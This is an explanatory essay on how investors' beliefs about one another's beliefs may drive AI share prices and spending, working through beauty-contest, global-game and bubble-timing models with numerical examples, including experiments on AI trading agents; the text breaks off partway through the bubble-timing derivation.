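# Higher-order beliefs in AI investment: how investors' guesses about each other move prices, spending and market forecasts of AI

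## Beliefs about other investors' beliefs and how they enter a price

A higher-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. Such beliefs matter in finance because many people buy assets to resell them, and the price they get depends on what somebody else thinks. Suppose an investor buys shares in an AI company today and will have to sell them in a year. The investor will not directly receive any profits the company earns in the 2030s, so the investor's return depends on how much buyers will pay in a year. That price depends on what those buyers then think of AI and what they expect later buyers to think.

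A great deal of money now depends on revenue that AI companies have not yet earned. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, ranks the present AI build-out among the largest technology-driven investment booms in American history. Investors may be funding it based only on their own judgment of what AI can do, or partly on what they think other investors believe. The idea that beliefs about other investors drive the boom is a hypothesis, and there are serious competing explanations.

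A first-order belief is a belief about the world itself, such as how capable AI will be in 2030. People form these beliefs from private and public signals. A private signal is evidence that only one investor has, such as a fund's own interviews with companies that have tried an AI product. A public signal is evidence that everyone sees, and that everyone knows the others see too, such as a model launch or a quarterly earnings report.

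A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If ten fund managers each read the same damaging memo about a company in private, all ten know what is in it, but none can be sure that the other nine know. If someone then reads the memo aloud to all ten in one room, its contents become common knowledge. The managers have learnt nothing new about the company, but each may now want to sell before the others do.

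An asset's fundamental value is the present value of the cash it will pay its holders, meaning that later payments count for less. A bubble is a price above fundamental value that buyers pay because they expect to resell at a higher price. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a survey from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, acknowledges that fundamental value is often difficult, "if not downright impossible", to work out in practice. AI companies are presumably even harder to value than the survey's example of a house, whose value depends on rents 50 or 100 years from now.

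According to the same survey, a bubble of this kind needs people to differ in what they know or believe. Suppose that trading in a share will stop at a known date. The last buyer can only collect the cash that the share pays, and so will not pay more than its fundamental value. If all investors have the same information, and this is common knowledge, the previous buyer can foresee this and will not overpay either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier buyer, so the bubble never starts. This reasoning fails when investors hold different beliefs, because a buyer may then hope to sell to someone who knows less or is more optimistic. Bubbles among people with identical beliefs are possible, but only under special conditions, such as an endless stream of new buyers.

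### Keynes's newspaper beauty contest

The best-known illustration of higher-order beliefs comes from John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), which compares professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average choice of all the readers. A reader who wants to win therefore ignores personal taste. Choosing the faces that most people find prettiest isn't enough either, because the other readers are also trying to guess the average. Each reader ends up estimating "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and Keynes suspected that some people carry this reasoning to the fourth and fifth degree.

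An arithmetic example in the same chapter supports the argument better than the photographs do. Keynes wrote that it is not sensible to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. Similarly, a buyer who thinks a share is worth 20 may sensibly pay 25 for it if they firmly expect others to pay 30 by then. Neither case requires anyone to be foolish. Keynes insisted that professionals can trade this way among themselves, even with no gullible public to sell to and when they all know that someone will be left with the loss.

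Keynes granted that patient investors exist, and that it matters greatly whether they or the game-players dominate the market. But patient investors face several obstacles to correcting prices. Forecasting ten years of profit is harder than guessing next quarter's mood. An investor who means to sit through price swings needs larger reserves and cannot safely borrow much. Committees and boards also tend to punish a manager who departs from the crowd and is wrong for a while. Keynes called forecasting market psychology "speculation" and forecasting an asset's yield over its whole life "enterprise", and he did not think that speculation always wins.

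The chapter also links share prices to construction. Building a new business makes no sense if a similar one costs less to buy on the stock exchange, but an extravagant project may be worth starting if its owners can sell the shares at once for a profit. So if investors' beliefs about each other's beliefs move share prices, they can also change how many data centres get built.

### The average belief about the average belief

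Keynes gave no model of his beauty contest. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) provides one in which every trader is rational.

Let θ be the true value of a share. Everyone sees a public signal y, and each investor also sees a private signal x, which equals θ plus a random error that differs from one investor to the next. Call the precision of the public signal α and that of the private signals β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so that a higher number means a more reliable signal. An investor who combines the two signals correctly weights each by its precision:

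own estimate of θ = (αy + βx) / (α + β)

Now average over all investors. Their private errors cancel out, so the average private signal is θ itself:

average belief = (αy + βθ) / (α + β)

Suppose the true value is 60, the public signal is 100, and public and private signals are equally precise. The average belief is then 80, halfway between the true value and the public signal.

Next, ask each investor to guess that average belief. The investor knows that everybody has seen the 100, so that part needs no guessing. The other part is the average of everyone's private signals, which is θ, and the investor's best guess at θ is the estimate already made. Those estimates average 80. The average belief about the average belief is therefore halfway between 100 and 80, which is 90. Repeat the step and the next order is halfway between 100 and 90, which is 95. In general, for the belief of order k,

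k-th average belief = (1 − wᵏ) y + wᵏ θ, where w = β / (α + β)

Since w is less than one, wᵏ shrinks towards zero as k grows. The truth drops out and only the public signal remains.

If each holder keeps the share for one period and then sells it to the next holder, today's price is the average expectation of tomorrow's price, which is in turn the average expectation of the price after that, and so on until the share pays out its true value. Each further sale adds one order of belief. The table gives the resulting prices when private and public signals are equally precise, and when private signals are three times as precise as the public one.

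| Trading dates left before the payout | Price, equal precision | Price, private signals three times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 90 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 95 | 83.1 |
| 10 | almost 100 | 97.7 |

When three trading dates remain and public and private information are equally precise, investors on average believe the share is worth 80 but pay 95. Each expects to sell at about the price paid. The first holders actually sell for 90, the next sell for 80, and the last collect 60. Better private research slows the price's drift towards the public number but does not stop it, because research that others cannot see is a poor predictor of what they will pay.

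A price set by short-term holders therefore relies too heavily on public information, which can push it too high or too low. If the true value were 100 and the public signal 60, the same steps would give 80, 70 and 65, and the share would be too cheap. Higher-order beliefs alone are therefore no reason to expect AI shares to be overpriced. They are a reason to expect launches, headlines and earnings calls to affect the price more than their accuracy justifies, and individual funds' own findings to affect it less.

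The simple version leaves out that investors also learn from prices. In the full model of Allen and colleagues, traders dislike risk, live for two periods, and see all past and current prices, but random trading by outsiders makes those prices less informative. The effect is weaker in this model but still present. Averaged over the random trading, the price is further from the true value than the average belief is at every date but the last, and it closes the gap slowly. The table shows the extreme case, which the market approaches as traders become so averse to risk that they hardly trade on what they know. If traders are instead indifferent to risk or perfectly informed, prices reveal the true value and the gap disappears.

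How long investors hold an asset also affects its price. Allen and colleagues compare short-term traders with long-term ones in a market with two trading dates and very noisy outside trading. With the numbers above, short-term holders would set an average price of 90 at the first date and 80 at the second, while holders who stay to the end would set 80 at both. Most real markets contain both kinds of holder, and Allen and colleagues argue that some of the lean remains as long as some owners must sell before the asset has paid out.

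Allen and colleagues overstated their result when they wrote that any model in which higher-order beliefs help to set prices will show too much reliance on public information. In *The Beauty Contest and Short-Term Trading*, Cespa and Vives (2015) studied a market in which outsiders' buying and selling persists from one date to the next. Short-term investors there still guess at one another's opinions, and prices reflect average expectations about the outsiders' trades as well as about fundamentals. Yet prices need not be less informative, partly because investors look back at earlier trading and correct what they had inferred from it. Evidence is therefore needed to tell whether such guessing makes AI share prices less informative. Allen and colleagues also say that their 2006 model does not explain a rapid run-up followed by a crash.

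### Four explanations of high AI prices and spending

Plain optimism could explain the prices of AI shares without a beauty contest. On this reading, investors look at what AI systems can already do, expect much more, and pay for the profits they foresee. CEIBS's *AI Bubble*, a guide for investors from a business school in Shanghai, gives this reading some support. On 19 October 2026, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, cost about 18 times the company's expected annual earnings, a low ratio compared with those of the leading technology shares in the dot-com boom. But Nvidia's earnings come largely from other companies' spending on AI. If that spending is a mistake, the expected earnings are wrong too, and the ratio will look low until orders stop.

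Investors can also be too optimistic for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about each other. In the model in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026), investors see a noisy sign that capital is earning unusually high returns, price capital as if those returns were permanent, and revise their view as evidence comes in. Prices rise too far and then correct, though no investor is guessing what the others think. Showing that AI shares are overpriced would therefore not be enough to show that higher-order beliefs are the cause.

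The higher-order explanation is that investors buy because they expect others to keep buying. Wiggins (2026), in *Short-Term Market Moves Won’t Give Us the Answers on AI*, describes short-term traders who adjust their positions to how they think other investors will react to each piece of AI news, often regardless of whether the news means anything. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement. Wiggins also describes investors who care about fundamentals but overreact because they are so unsure, and the two groups would look much the same to an outside observer.

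A race between firms could produce high spending even if everyone agreed about AI and knew that they agreed. *The AI investment race*, by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. Part of what each company spends creates no new value and only takes a winning place from a rival, so together they spend too much. In the model, which uses figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and around three times where demand responds less to price. Each company has to predict what its rivals will do, which is a belief about others, but the prediction matters because rivals' data centres take away customers, whatever those rivals think about AI.

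The race between AI companies explains their spending better than their share prices. According to Fortune's (2026) account of the BIS annual report, BIS economists expect the sector's total payoff, after investment costs, to fall as competition pushes spending up, and possibly to turn negative. Shareholders who understood this should lower their valuations of the whole group. High share prices alongside high spending therefore need another explanation, such as each company's shareholders believing that their company will win.

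A change in interest rates can also move AI shares a long way while beliefs about AI stay the same, because most of the profit that people hope for from AI lies well in the future. A payment of 100 due in ten years is worth about 82 today at an interest rate of 2%, and about 61 at 5%. Keynes deliberately held the interest rate fixed in the beauty-contest chapter, planning to add its effect back afterwards. Saratoga RIM's *2026 Q3 Letter to Investors & Latticework Series Conclusion* (2026) argues that very low rates after the financial crisis of 2008 made risky assets attractive because safe bonds offered so little, and that the price of savings rose in the third quarter of 2026, though an investment firm's letter is not strong evidence on causes. More usefully, CEIBS observes that, on some measures, large American companies outside Big Tech traded at even more extreme multiples than the market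 as a whole, and that other countries' markets showed similar patterns, which enthusiasm for AI cannot easily explain.

These explanations can all be partly true at once, and they reinforce one another. In Caballero's model, a high valuation makes firms build faster, and the building boom raises interest rates. If firms have built enough capital before prices correct, the economy settles at a permanently higher level of capital with lower interest rates. If the correction comes too early, the economy returns to where it began. Caballero's figures are illustrative, and he does not fit the model to data. But the model does show that an excessive price can help create some of the fundamentals, so fundamentals and a bubble are not always competing explanations.

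Cheap money may also be linked to the beauty contest. In the lecture slides *Bubbles and Speculation*, Caballero suggests that exuberance is more likely when money is plentiful, and points to Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke and rose sharply in price after the Federal Reserve injected large amounts of cash into markets during the pandemic. If that is right, low interest rates may determine whether a bubble forms at all, with shared stories determining which assets it forms in.

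### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

One sign of higher-order beliefs is a price that moves on facts already known. In November 1997, the journal *Nature* published results for a drug from EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, and its shares rose 28% to $15.25. By a Friday in May 1998 they were at $12. That Sunday, the *New York Times* ran an article about two EntreMed drugs, including the one covered in *Nature*, that shrank tumours in mice. On Monday the shares touched $85 and closed at $51.81. The jump is easy to interpret as a beauty contest, in which the article made everyone aware that everyone else had seen what specialists already knew, and traders bought because they expected others to buy.

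The company's finance chief gave a simpler explanation, saying that the article had made more people aware of the research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. People who get excited when they hear of a discovery late are changing their first-order beliefs, so a jump on old news only suggests, by itself, that higher-order beliefs moved the price. It becomes good evidence if the investors who traded can be shown to have already known the facts, or if they say they traded because of what they expected others to do. Interest rates and the race are easier to rule out as causes, provided that nothing else happened that day.

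Plain optimism is a weaker explanation for people who hold or keep buying shares they themselves call overpriced. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Billionaire CEO*, reports that in October 2026 a chief executive called AI the biggest bubble of our lifetime and still urged investors to keep buying while prices climbed. This is Keynes's arithmetic in reverse and a very open statement of a higher-order motive, but it is only one person talking to the press. There are other reasons to hold an overpriced share. A fund manager may fear being the only one to miss a rise, or may be gambling with clients' money and keeping part of the gains but none of the losses.

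Survey evidence for higher-order beliefs requires asking the same people what they think a share is worth, what they think others think, and what they own. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which a record net 38% of fund managers said that companies were overinvesting in AI (the share who saw too much investment minus the share who saw too little). That is a judgement about companies' spending, and it fits the race explanation as well as any other.

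The third sign, prices that fall while capability rises, may be the weakest, although it looks the clearest. It counts against the simplest version of the capability explanation, in which share prices track what AI can do. But prices already reflect investors' expectations, so they can fall if capability rises less than expected. They can also fall because competition passes the gains to customers, as the race explanation holds, or because interest rates rise. Attributing the fall to beliefs about other investors would therefore require checking bond yields, forecasts of AI companies' earnings, and the share prices of companies unrelated to AI whose profits are also expected far in the future. If none of these had moved much, and sellers talked mainly about other sellers, the higher-order explanation would be considerably stronger.

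A crash also doesn't prove that the earlier price was a bubble. *Why Bubbles Occur* cites a count by Greenwood and colleagues of 40 booms in American industries between 1928 and 2012 in which share prices more than doubled within two years. Over the next two years, prices fell by at least 40% in 21 of them and kept rising in the other 19, by 46% on average. An investor who knew only that prices had doubled would have faced roughly even odds of a crash.

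## Global games: how a small loss of confidence can stop funding all at once

The influence of public news on prices can explain why AI shares overreact, but not why funders who were content last month would all leave this month. Economists study such sudden stops as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose.

Suppose many lenders have financed a data centre, and their loans come up for renewal before it opens. If enough of them renew, the data centre opens and pays everyone back. If too many refuse, it runs out of cash and the lenders who renewed lose money. Each lender therefore wants to renew if the others renew and refuse if the others refuse. "All renew" and "all refuse" are both equilibria, meaning that no lender can gain by being the only one to act differently. Because there are two equilibria, we can't predict from this theory which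 one will occur, or whether a rise in interest rates would move the lenders from one to the other.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme published a solution in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied it to attacks on fixed exchange rates in 1998. In *Global Games* (2000), Morris and Shin trace the two equilibria to economists' simplifying assumptions that the state of the economy is common knowledge and that everyone is certain what everyone else will do. A global game drops these assumptions. Each person sees the situation with a slightly different error, and often only one equilibrium remains.

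### A worked example: financing a data centre

The following example adapts Morris and Shin's model of debt, with invented numbers. A project of strength s survives if the share of funders who leave is below s, so a project of strength 0.6 can lose almost 60% of its funders and still survive. A funder who stays gains 20 if the project survives and loses 30 if it fails. A funder who leaves gets 0. Staying breaks even when the chance of survival is 60%, because 0.6 × 20 equals 0.4 × 30.

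If s is common knowledge, it determines the outcome only in extreme cases. A project with s below 0 fails even if everyone stays, and one with s above 1 survives even if everyone leaves. Between 0 and 1 there are two equilibria, one where everyone stays and the project survives, and one where everyone leaves and it fails.

Now suppose that each funder sees only a private signal, equal to s plus an error. The error is equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1, and the funders know nothing else about s. A funder whose signal is below 0.02 thinks there is less than a 60% chance that s is above 0, and leaves whatever the others do. These departures alone cause every project with s below 0.10 to fail, including some that could otherwise have survived. If s is 0.05, for example, 35% of funders see a signal below 0.02 and leave, but the project can survive losing only 5%.

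The other funders can work out that projects below 0.10 fail, so they leave if their own signal is below 0.12, and every project weaker than 0.18 then fails too. The same reasoning works downwards from the top. Funders with signals above 1.02 stay whatever the others do, so every project stronger than 0.93 succeeds, which gives more funders a reason to stay.

| Rounds of reasoning | Project certainly fails below | Project certainly survives above |
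|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The two columns meet at a strength of 0.6, the threshold below which funders withdraw and above which they stay. Each round adds one order of belief, as each further sale did in the beauty contest. More accurate signals lead to smaller steps and more rounds, but the columns still meet at 0.6.

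There is a much shorter way to find the threshold. Consider the marginal funder, whose signal leaves them exactly undecided. This funder doesn't know whether their own signal is among the highest or the lowest. If it is the highest, everyone else has seen something worse and will leave. If it is the lowest, everyone else will stay. Every rank in between is equally likely, so the marginal funder treats every share of leavers, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that this share is below s is simply s, and the funder is undecided when

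20 × s = 30 × (1 − s), which gives s = 30 / (20 + 30) = 0.6

Morris and Shin prove that this shortcut works for any pattern of errors if people start with no view about s, and that it works approximately for other starting views if the errors are small. They also point out that an investor who estimates s, treats every share of leavers as equally likely and picks the better option will make the same choice as one who has worked through every round. Investors therefore don't have to reason through twenty orders of belief for the theory to apply, although this is not evidence that lenders follow the simpler rule.

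Near the threshold, a small loss of strength can make every funder leave a project. If the errors are never larger than 0.01, all funders stay at a strength of 0.62 but leave if it falls to 0.59. No funder would leave a project of strength 0.9 after the same loss of 0.03.

Funding can stop even if the project doesn't change. Suppose the safe return rises by 5, perhaps because government bonds pay more. Leaving now earns 5 instead of 0, and the marginal funder is undecided when 20s − 30(1 − s) = 5. The threshold rises to 35/50, or 0.7, and a project of strength 0.65 loses all its funding. A single lender who had made the whole loan would have stayed, because staying would earn a certain 20 and leaving would earn 5. The higher safe return stops this project only because each funder worries about how the others will respond to it. A change in the cost of money can therefore act through higher-order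 beliefs, so the two are not always rival explanations.

All the funders would be better off if they could agree to stay. Any project with s above 0 survives if nobody leaves, and each funder then earns 20. Projects with strengths between 0 and 0.6 fail only because the funders cannot rely on each other.

Collateral, the property that lenders can seize, can make this worse. For a data centre, it would be the building and its chips. In Morris and Shin's model, a renewed loan pays 1 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a lender who leaves takes the collateral. Better collateral protects lenders, but it also makes leaving more attractive and so raises the threshold. In the example they plot, a loan without collateral is worth 0.50 before anyone learns about the project. With collateral of 0.2, the loan is worth only about 0.22, and its value returns to 0.50 only when the collateral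 covers half the loan.

Reserves have the opposite effect. In the 1998 model of currency attacks, speculators bet against a fixed exchange rate and win if enough others join in. A central bank that arranges a credit line makes an attack less likely, and when errors are very small, the whole benefit comes from discouraging speculators rather than from spending the money. An AI company with a large unused credit line might be safer for the same reason.

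The example applies only where many separate funders can each withdraw and the project needs most of them. It fits a data-centre builder that must renew its loans, or an AI company that depends on new funding rounds. It is a much poorer fit for a hyperscaler that pays for construction out of its own profits.

### Public news can bring back several equilibria

The funders above had only private signals. Suppose that they also see a public signal, such as a rating agency's report on the project, and that all errors follow a bell curve. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices* (2006), restate a result of Morris and Shin's: there is a single equilibrium, whatever the report says, if and only if

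public precision / √(private precision) ≤ √(2π), or about 2.5

Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. If the public report has a standard error of 0.2, funders' private signals must have standard errors of about 0.10 or less. If the report's standard error is 0.1, the limit for private signals falls to about 0.025. Halving the public error therefore cuts the largest allowable private error to a quarter of its previous size.

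Accurate private signals favour a single equilibrium because each funder relies on evidence that the others cannot see, which makes funders hard to predict. An accurate public report gives all funders the same starting point, and they all know that they share it. Each funder then does best by doing what it expects the others to do, so either staying or leaving can be an equilibrium. A perfectly accurate report would make s common knowledge and fully restore the original problem of multiple equilibria.

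The table applies Angeletos and Werning's equation to the data-centre example, for a public report with a standard error of 0.2.

| Strength according to the report | Threshold, private error 0.02 | Threshold, private error 0.08 | Threshold, private error 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.10, 0.25 or 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.02, 0.55 or 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

When private signals are very accurate, the report hardly matters. With private errors of 0.08, there is still only one equilibrium, but the report moves the threshold a long way. A project whose true strength is 0.65 survives if the report puts it at 0.6 and fails if the report puts it at 0.5. Errors of that size are common in the report, which is much less accurate than any funder's own signal. It still has a large effect because each funder knows that all the others have read it.

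With private errors of 0.16, the condition fails. After a report of 0.6, the funders might abandon almost every project or almost none, and the theory does not determine which.

### Share prices are public signals too

Rating reports come from outside the market, but funders also watch prices, which their own trading helps to set. Angeletos and Werning argue that learning from such prices undermines the single threshold. In their model, people first trade an asset whose payout depends on s and then decide whether to stay or leave. When their private signals are more accurate, they trade on them more heavily, so the price reveals more about s. If private errors halve, private precision rises fourfold and the precision of the price rises sixteenfold, so the ratio in the condition above rises eightfold.

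Better private research leads to a single equilibrium when the public signal is fixed, but it eventually brings back several equilibria when the public signal is a market price, because it makes the price more informative. A drop in random trading by outsiders has the same effect on the price and also brings back several equilibria.

The price itself can have more than one possible value if the asset's payout depends on whether funders stay. When the share price is high, fewer funders leave, so the company does better, which justifies the high price. A low price can justify itself in the same way by driving funders out. Over some range, a higher price makes people want to buy more of the asset, and supply can then equal demand at three different prices. This is the closest that global games come to explaining a revaluation, since the price could jump between these levels without any news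 about the technology.

Angeletos and Werning qualify this result with a variation in which the asset's payout depends partly on chance events unrelated to s. People then trade less heavily on what they know, the price never becomes very precise, and a single equilibrium returns once private signals are accurate enough. When the payout depends on whether people stay, several equilibria remain even with these chance events. They also find that less noise can make outcomes more sensitive to random trading even when there is only one equilibrium, so prices can make funding less stable whether there is one equilibrium or several.

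Their objection is strongest for listed AI companies, whose lenders can see the share price all day. It matters less for a private data-centre project with no traded shares or bonds, though its lenders probably watch the prices of similar companies.

Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this among the criticisms of their theory, along with the question of what the noisy signals are in real life. Without an answer to that question, nobody can calculate the ratio for an actual group of lenders. One reply is that the signals need not be taken literally. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, treat the signals mostly as an indirect way to make people unsure what others will do. They show that even a very large population has a single outcome if people are unsure how their own optimism ranks among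 the others' and are sufficiently confident that everyone else is equally unsure. On this view, an analyst would look for uncertainty about rank in a market, whatever causes it.

### A sudden fall can do more harm than a slow one

A large shock is one possible cause. *Crises* (Morris and Yildiz, 2016) describes a model in which each investor's expected return has a shared part and a personal part, and investors see only the total. After a moderate disappointment, an investor can reasonably attribute some of it to personal bad luck and suppose that others are more hopeful, which can justify staying invested. After an enormous disappointment, the investor attributes it to the shared part, because shared shocks of that size do happen and personal ones hardly ever do. The investor then has no idea whether others are more or less pessimistic, like the marginal funder in the data-centre example.

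In this model, investing pays the expected return, plus the share of people who invest, minus one. At an expected return of 0.4, investing is worthwhile only if more than 60% of people invest. If the return has slid to 0.4 slowly, most people may keep investing because they expect others to. If it drops to 0.4 in one large shock, each person considers any share of people investing, from none to all, equally likely. They therefore expect 50% on average, which is too few, and stop investing. A crisis can begin when returns fall so low that people stop investing even after a slow decline, or when returns fall suddenly to a level at which investment could have survived a slow decline.

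The result requires very large shared shocks to be much more common than a bell curve implies, and very large personal shocks to be rarer than shared ones. If both follow a bell curve, the size of the shock has no special importance. Morris and Yildiz cite a long line of research showing that extreme changes in share returns, exchange rates and national income are unusually frequent. The assumption about personal shocks has less direct support. Their opening example, Mario Draghi's July 2012 promise to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, illustrates the result but doesn't test it.

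Whether people act together also depends on the shape of the network connecting them. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, study people who need only their immediate neighbours to join them in a risky project, and who can see the private signals of everyone within a certain distance. As that distance grows, everybody becomes nearly certain whether the project is good. On a two-dimensional grid, they then almost always act together, but on a line, if the project requires high enough confidence, nobody ever joins, however far they can see.

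The difference comes from how well you can predict the signals that your neighbour sees and you don't. On a line, your neighbour sees only one such signal, which you can't predict, so doubt passes from neighbour to neighbour until nobody dares to act. On a grid, your neighbour sees many such signals, and their average is easy to predict. If AI funding runs in chains, in which a lender depends on a builder and the builder on one large customer, it could be more fragile than the quality of investors' information suggests. This is only a possibility, because the proofs concern idealised, infinite networks.

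### When the investors are AI systems

AI systems make a growing number of trading decisions, so their behaviour in coordination games matters. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, put AI and human investors together in a global game with payoffs like those in the data-centre example. They consider three ways AI investors may differ from people.

AI investors may have more accurate private signals. This doesn't change the threshold, but fewer investors leave sound projects by mistake and more leave weak ones. They may also rely on the same data and similar models, which gives public information more weight and makes multiple equilibria more likely.

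Speed does move the threshold. Suppose that AI investors always get out in time when they try to leave, while human investors succeed with probability p. If μ is the share of investors that are AI systems, the threshold in the example becomes

0.6 × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

If human investors have a 50% chance of getting out in time, the threshold is 0.30 with no AI investors, 0.45 when half the investors are AI systems and 0.60 when all of them are. Projects become more fragile because departures do more damage, and any technology that let investors leave faster would have the same effect. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that crises that once took days or weeks will unfold in minutes or hours, but they base this on a model and haven't measured it.

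In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a simulated mutual fund with 50 investors. Thirty of them had to choose between redeeming their shares immediately for a payment of 1 and staying in the fund. The fund had to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so each redemption hurt the investors who stayed. The fund's strength ranged from 0.4 to 1. Below 0.5, redeeming was the best choice whatever the others did, and above about 0.77, staying was the best choice. In between, "all redeem" and "all stay" were both equilibria.

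Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the highest payoff, and trained for 500,000 plays in each of 25 separate runs. The second was a large language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which read a short description of the fund and reasoned before deciding. Each of these investors was a separate copy of the model and had no contact with the others.

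| Condition | Theory | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the fund's strength | Either outcome between 0.5 and 0.77 | All switch together at about 0.56 | Split between redeeming and staying |
| The fund may default, with the same average payoff | No change | Redeem far too often | Almost no change |
| Private signals with errors up to 0.01 | Single threshold at about 0.57 | Close to theory | Close to theory |
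| Private signals with errors up to 0.05 | Same threshold, more gradual change | Redeem too often | Close to theory |

The Q-learning investors redeemed too often under default risk because of how they learn. Redeeming always paid 1, while staying sometimes paid nothing, and each loss lowered the program's estimate of what staying was worth. The programs experimented less as training went on, so they had fewer chances to correct estimates that were too low. Many kept redeeming at strengths where staying was better whatever the others did. Slower learning delayed the problem but didn't remove it.

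The language-model investors all read the same description, but they split because they formed different beliefs about each other. Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort the investors' written reasoning. When everyone knew that the fund's strength was 0.55, some copies stayed because they expected the others to choose what was best for the group. Others redeemed because they expected caution from the rest, treated both choices as equally likely or prepared for the worst.

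When the investors had private signals instead, every copy expected the others to redeem if their signals fell below some cutoff, and they behaved much as the theory predicts. This illustrates the main idea of global games, that a little noise can make the outcome predictable when perfect information leaves it open. The fit is not exact. In the case that Anand and colleagues describe in detail, with a strength of 0.55 and errors of up to 0.05, 16 of the 30 investors redeemed, while the theory's formula gives an average of 21 or 22.

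The split is evidence that investors who use the same AI model will not automatically act alike, but it would be unwise to rely on it. The experiments used a single language model from 2025, and some copies explicitly identified the version with private signals as a global game, so they may have been applying a textbook answer. Fewer copies redeemed when Anand and colleagues removed every mention of a fund from the version without private signals, so the wording also affected the results. Investors in the private-signal experiments saw no share price or public report, either of which can bring back multiple equilibria.

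### What the theory predicts about revaluations, and what it cannot predict

Global games are mainly about whether funding continues. They bear on revaluations because the shares of a company that needs outside money are worth much less if the money stops, and because one stopped project can change what funders expect of similar ones. If AI funding does work like a coordination game, the theory predicts that:

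- **Reactions will be uneven.** The same bad news can do nothing to a project well above its threshold and end the funding of one just above it.
- **Better alternatives and faster exits will make funding more fragile.** Higher safe returns, larger losses for those who stay too long and quicker ways out all raise the threshold.
- **Public news will move funders more than equally accurate private news.** A widely read report can stop a project even when most funders have better information of their own.
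- **Sudden falls will be more dangerous than slow ones to the same level**, provided that very large shared shocks are as common as Morris and Yildiz assume.

It cannot predict:

- **Which outcome will follow when public information is very accurate.** Funding may continue or stop on the same facts.
- **How close a real project is to its threshold.** That would require knowing its strength, each funder's gains and losses, and the accuracy of the funders' signals.
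- **Whether higher-order beliefs caused a particular stop.** Funders also leave when they all conclude, separately, that a project is bad. To tell the two apart, one would need to know whether they would have stayed had they been sure of each other.
- **The date.** In the basic model, funding stops when strength falls below the threshold, and whatever lowers the strength or raises the threshold comes from outside the model. Steiner (2008), in *Coordination Cycles*, goes further by letting investors play repeatedly, with a risk of going bankrupt and missing later opportunities. An expected boom then makes them more cautious today, so the threshold rises and falls even when conditions stay the same. But if the game has no known last round, the model predicts only that there will be fluctuations, and not when they will come.

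## Bubble-timing models: why informed investors hold shares they think are overpriced

In a global game, a funder who expects the others to leave should leave too. An investor who holds an overpriced share wants to sell just before the others do, because the price keeps rising while they stay, but once they have left it is too late to sell. Bubble-timing models work out what investors do when they all have this aim and none knows how many others have noticed that the price is too high.

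In the best-known of these models, from Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), informed investors hold on to overpriced shares, in some cases even after every one of them knows that the price is too high. They do so although they have enough money between them to correct the price, don't mind risk and can wait as long as they like. Abreu and Brunnermeier built the model to answer a common argument against bubbles, which is that even if some investors are foolish, well-informed ones will sell overpriced shares until the price is right.

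### An unknown starting date

The boom begins with good news. A new technology raises profits, and for a while the share price deserves to grow quickly. At some date that nobody observes, t₀, the company's value stops keeping up. From then on, value grows only at the safe interest rate r, while the price carries on growing at the faster rate g. After x years of this, the part of the price that has no value behind it is

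bubble share = 1 − e^(−(g − r)x)

Take extra growth, g − r, of 30% a year. The bubble share is then 26% of the price after one year and 45% after two. (Growth compounds continuously here, so the price gains about 35% on value each year.)

Two groups trade the share. Enthusiasts believe the fast growth will last, and they buy whatever the informed investors sell, up to a limit. The informed investors notice the overpricing one after another, at an even pace, over a period η that starts at t₀. Each learns that the price is too high, but not how many of the others already know. Once a fraction κ of the informed investors have sold, the enthusiasts can buy no more, and the price drops at once to the fundamental value. Abreu and Brunnermeier also assume that the bubble bursts by itself at some maximum size, even if too few informed investors have sold.

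The model would produce no bubble if t₀ were common knowledge. Everyone would want to sell just before the last possible date of the boom, and the backward reasoning that rules out a bubble with a known last trading date would apply here too. In teaching notes on the model, Levin (2006) treats this as the main difference from a global game, where common knowledge leaves several outcomes possible. Here the only possible outcome is an immediate return to fundamental value, because investors are competing as well as coordinating.

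### The rule for selling

An informed investor can compare selling now with selling a moment later. Waiting earns the extra growth if the price holds, and costs the size of the fall if it breaks. Let h be the chance of a break per unit of time. The investor should hold while the expected loss is smaller than the extra growth, and sell everything when the two are equal:

h × size of the fall = g − r

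To find h, suppose every informed investor sells τ years after noticing. It takes ηκ years for a share κ of them to notice, and the last of these sells τ years later, so the price breaks ηκ + τ years after t₀.

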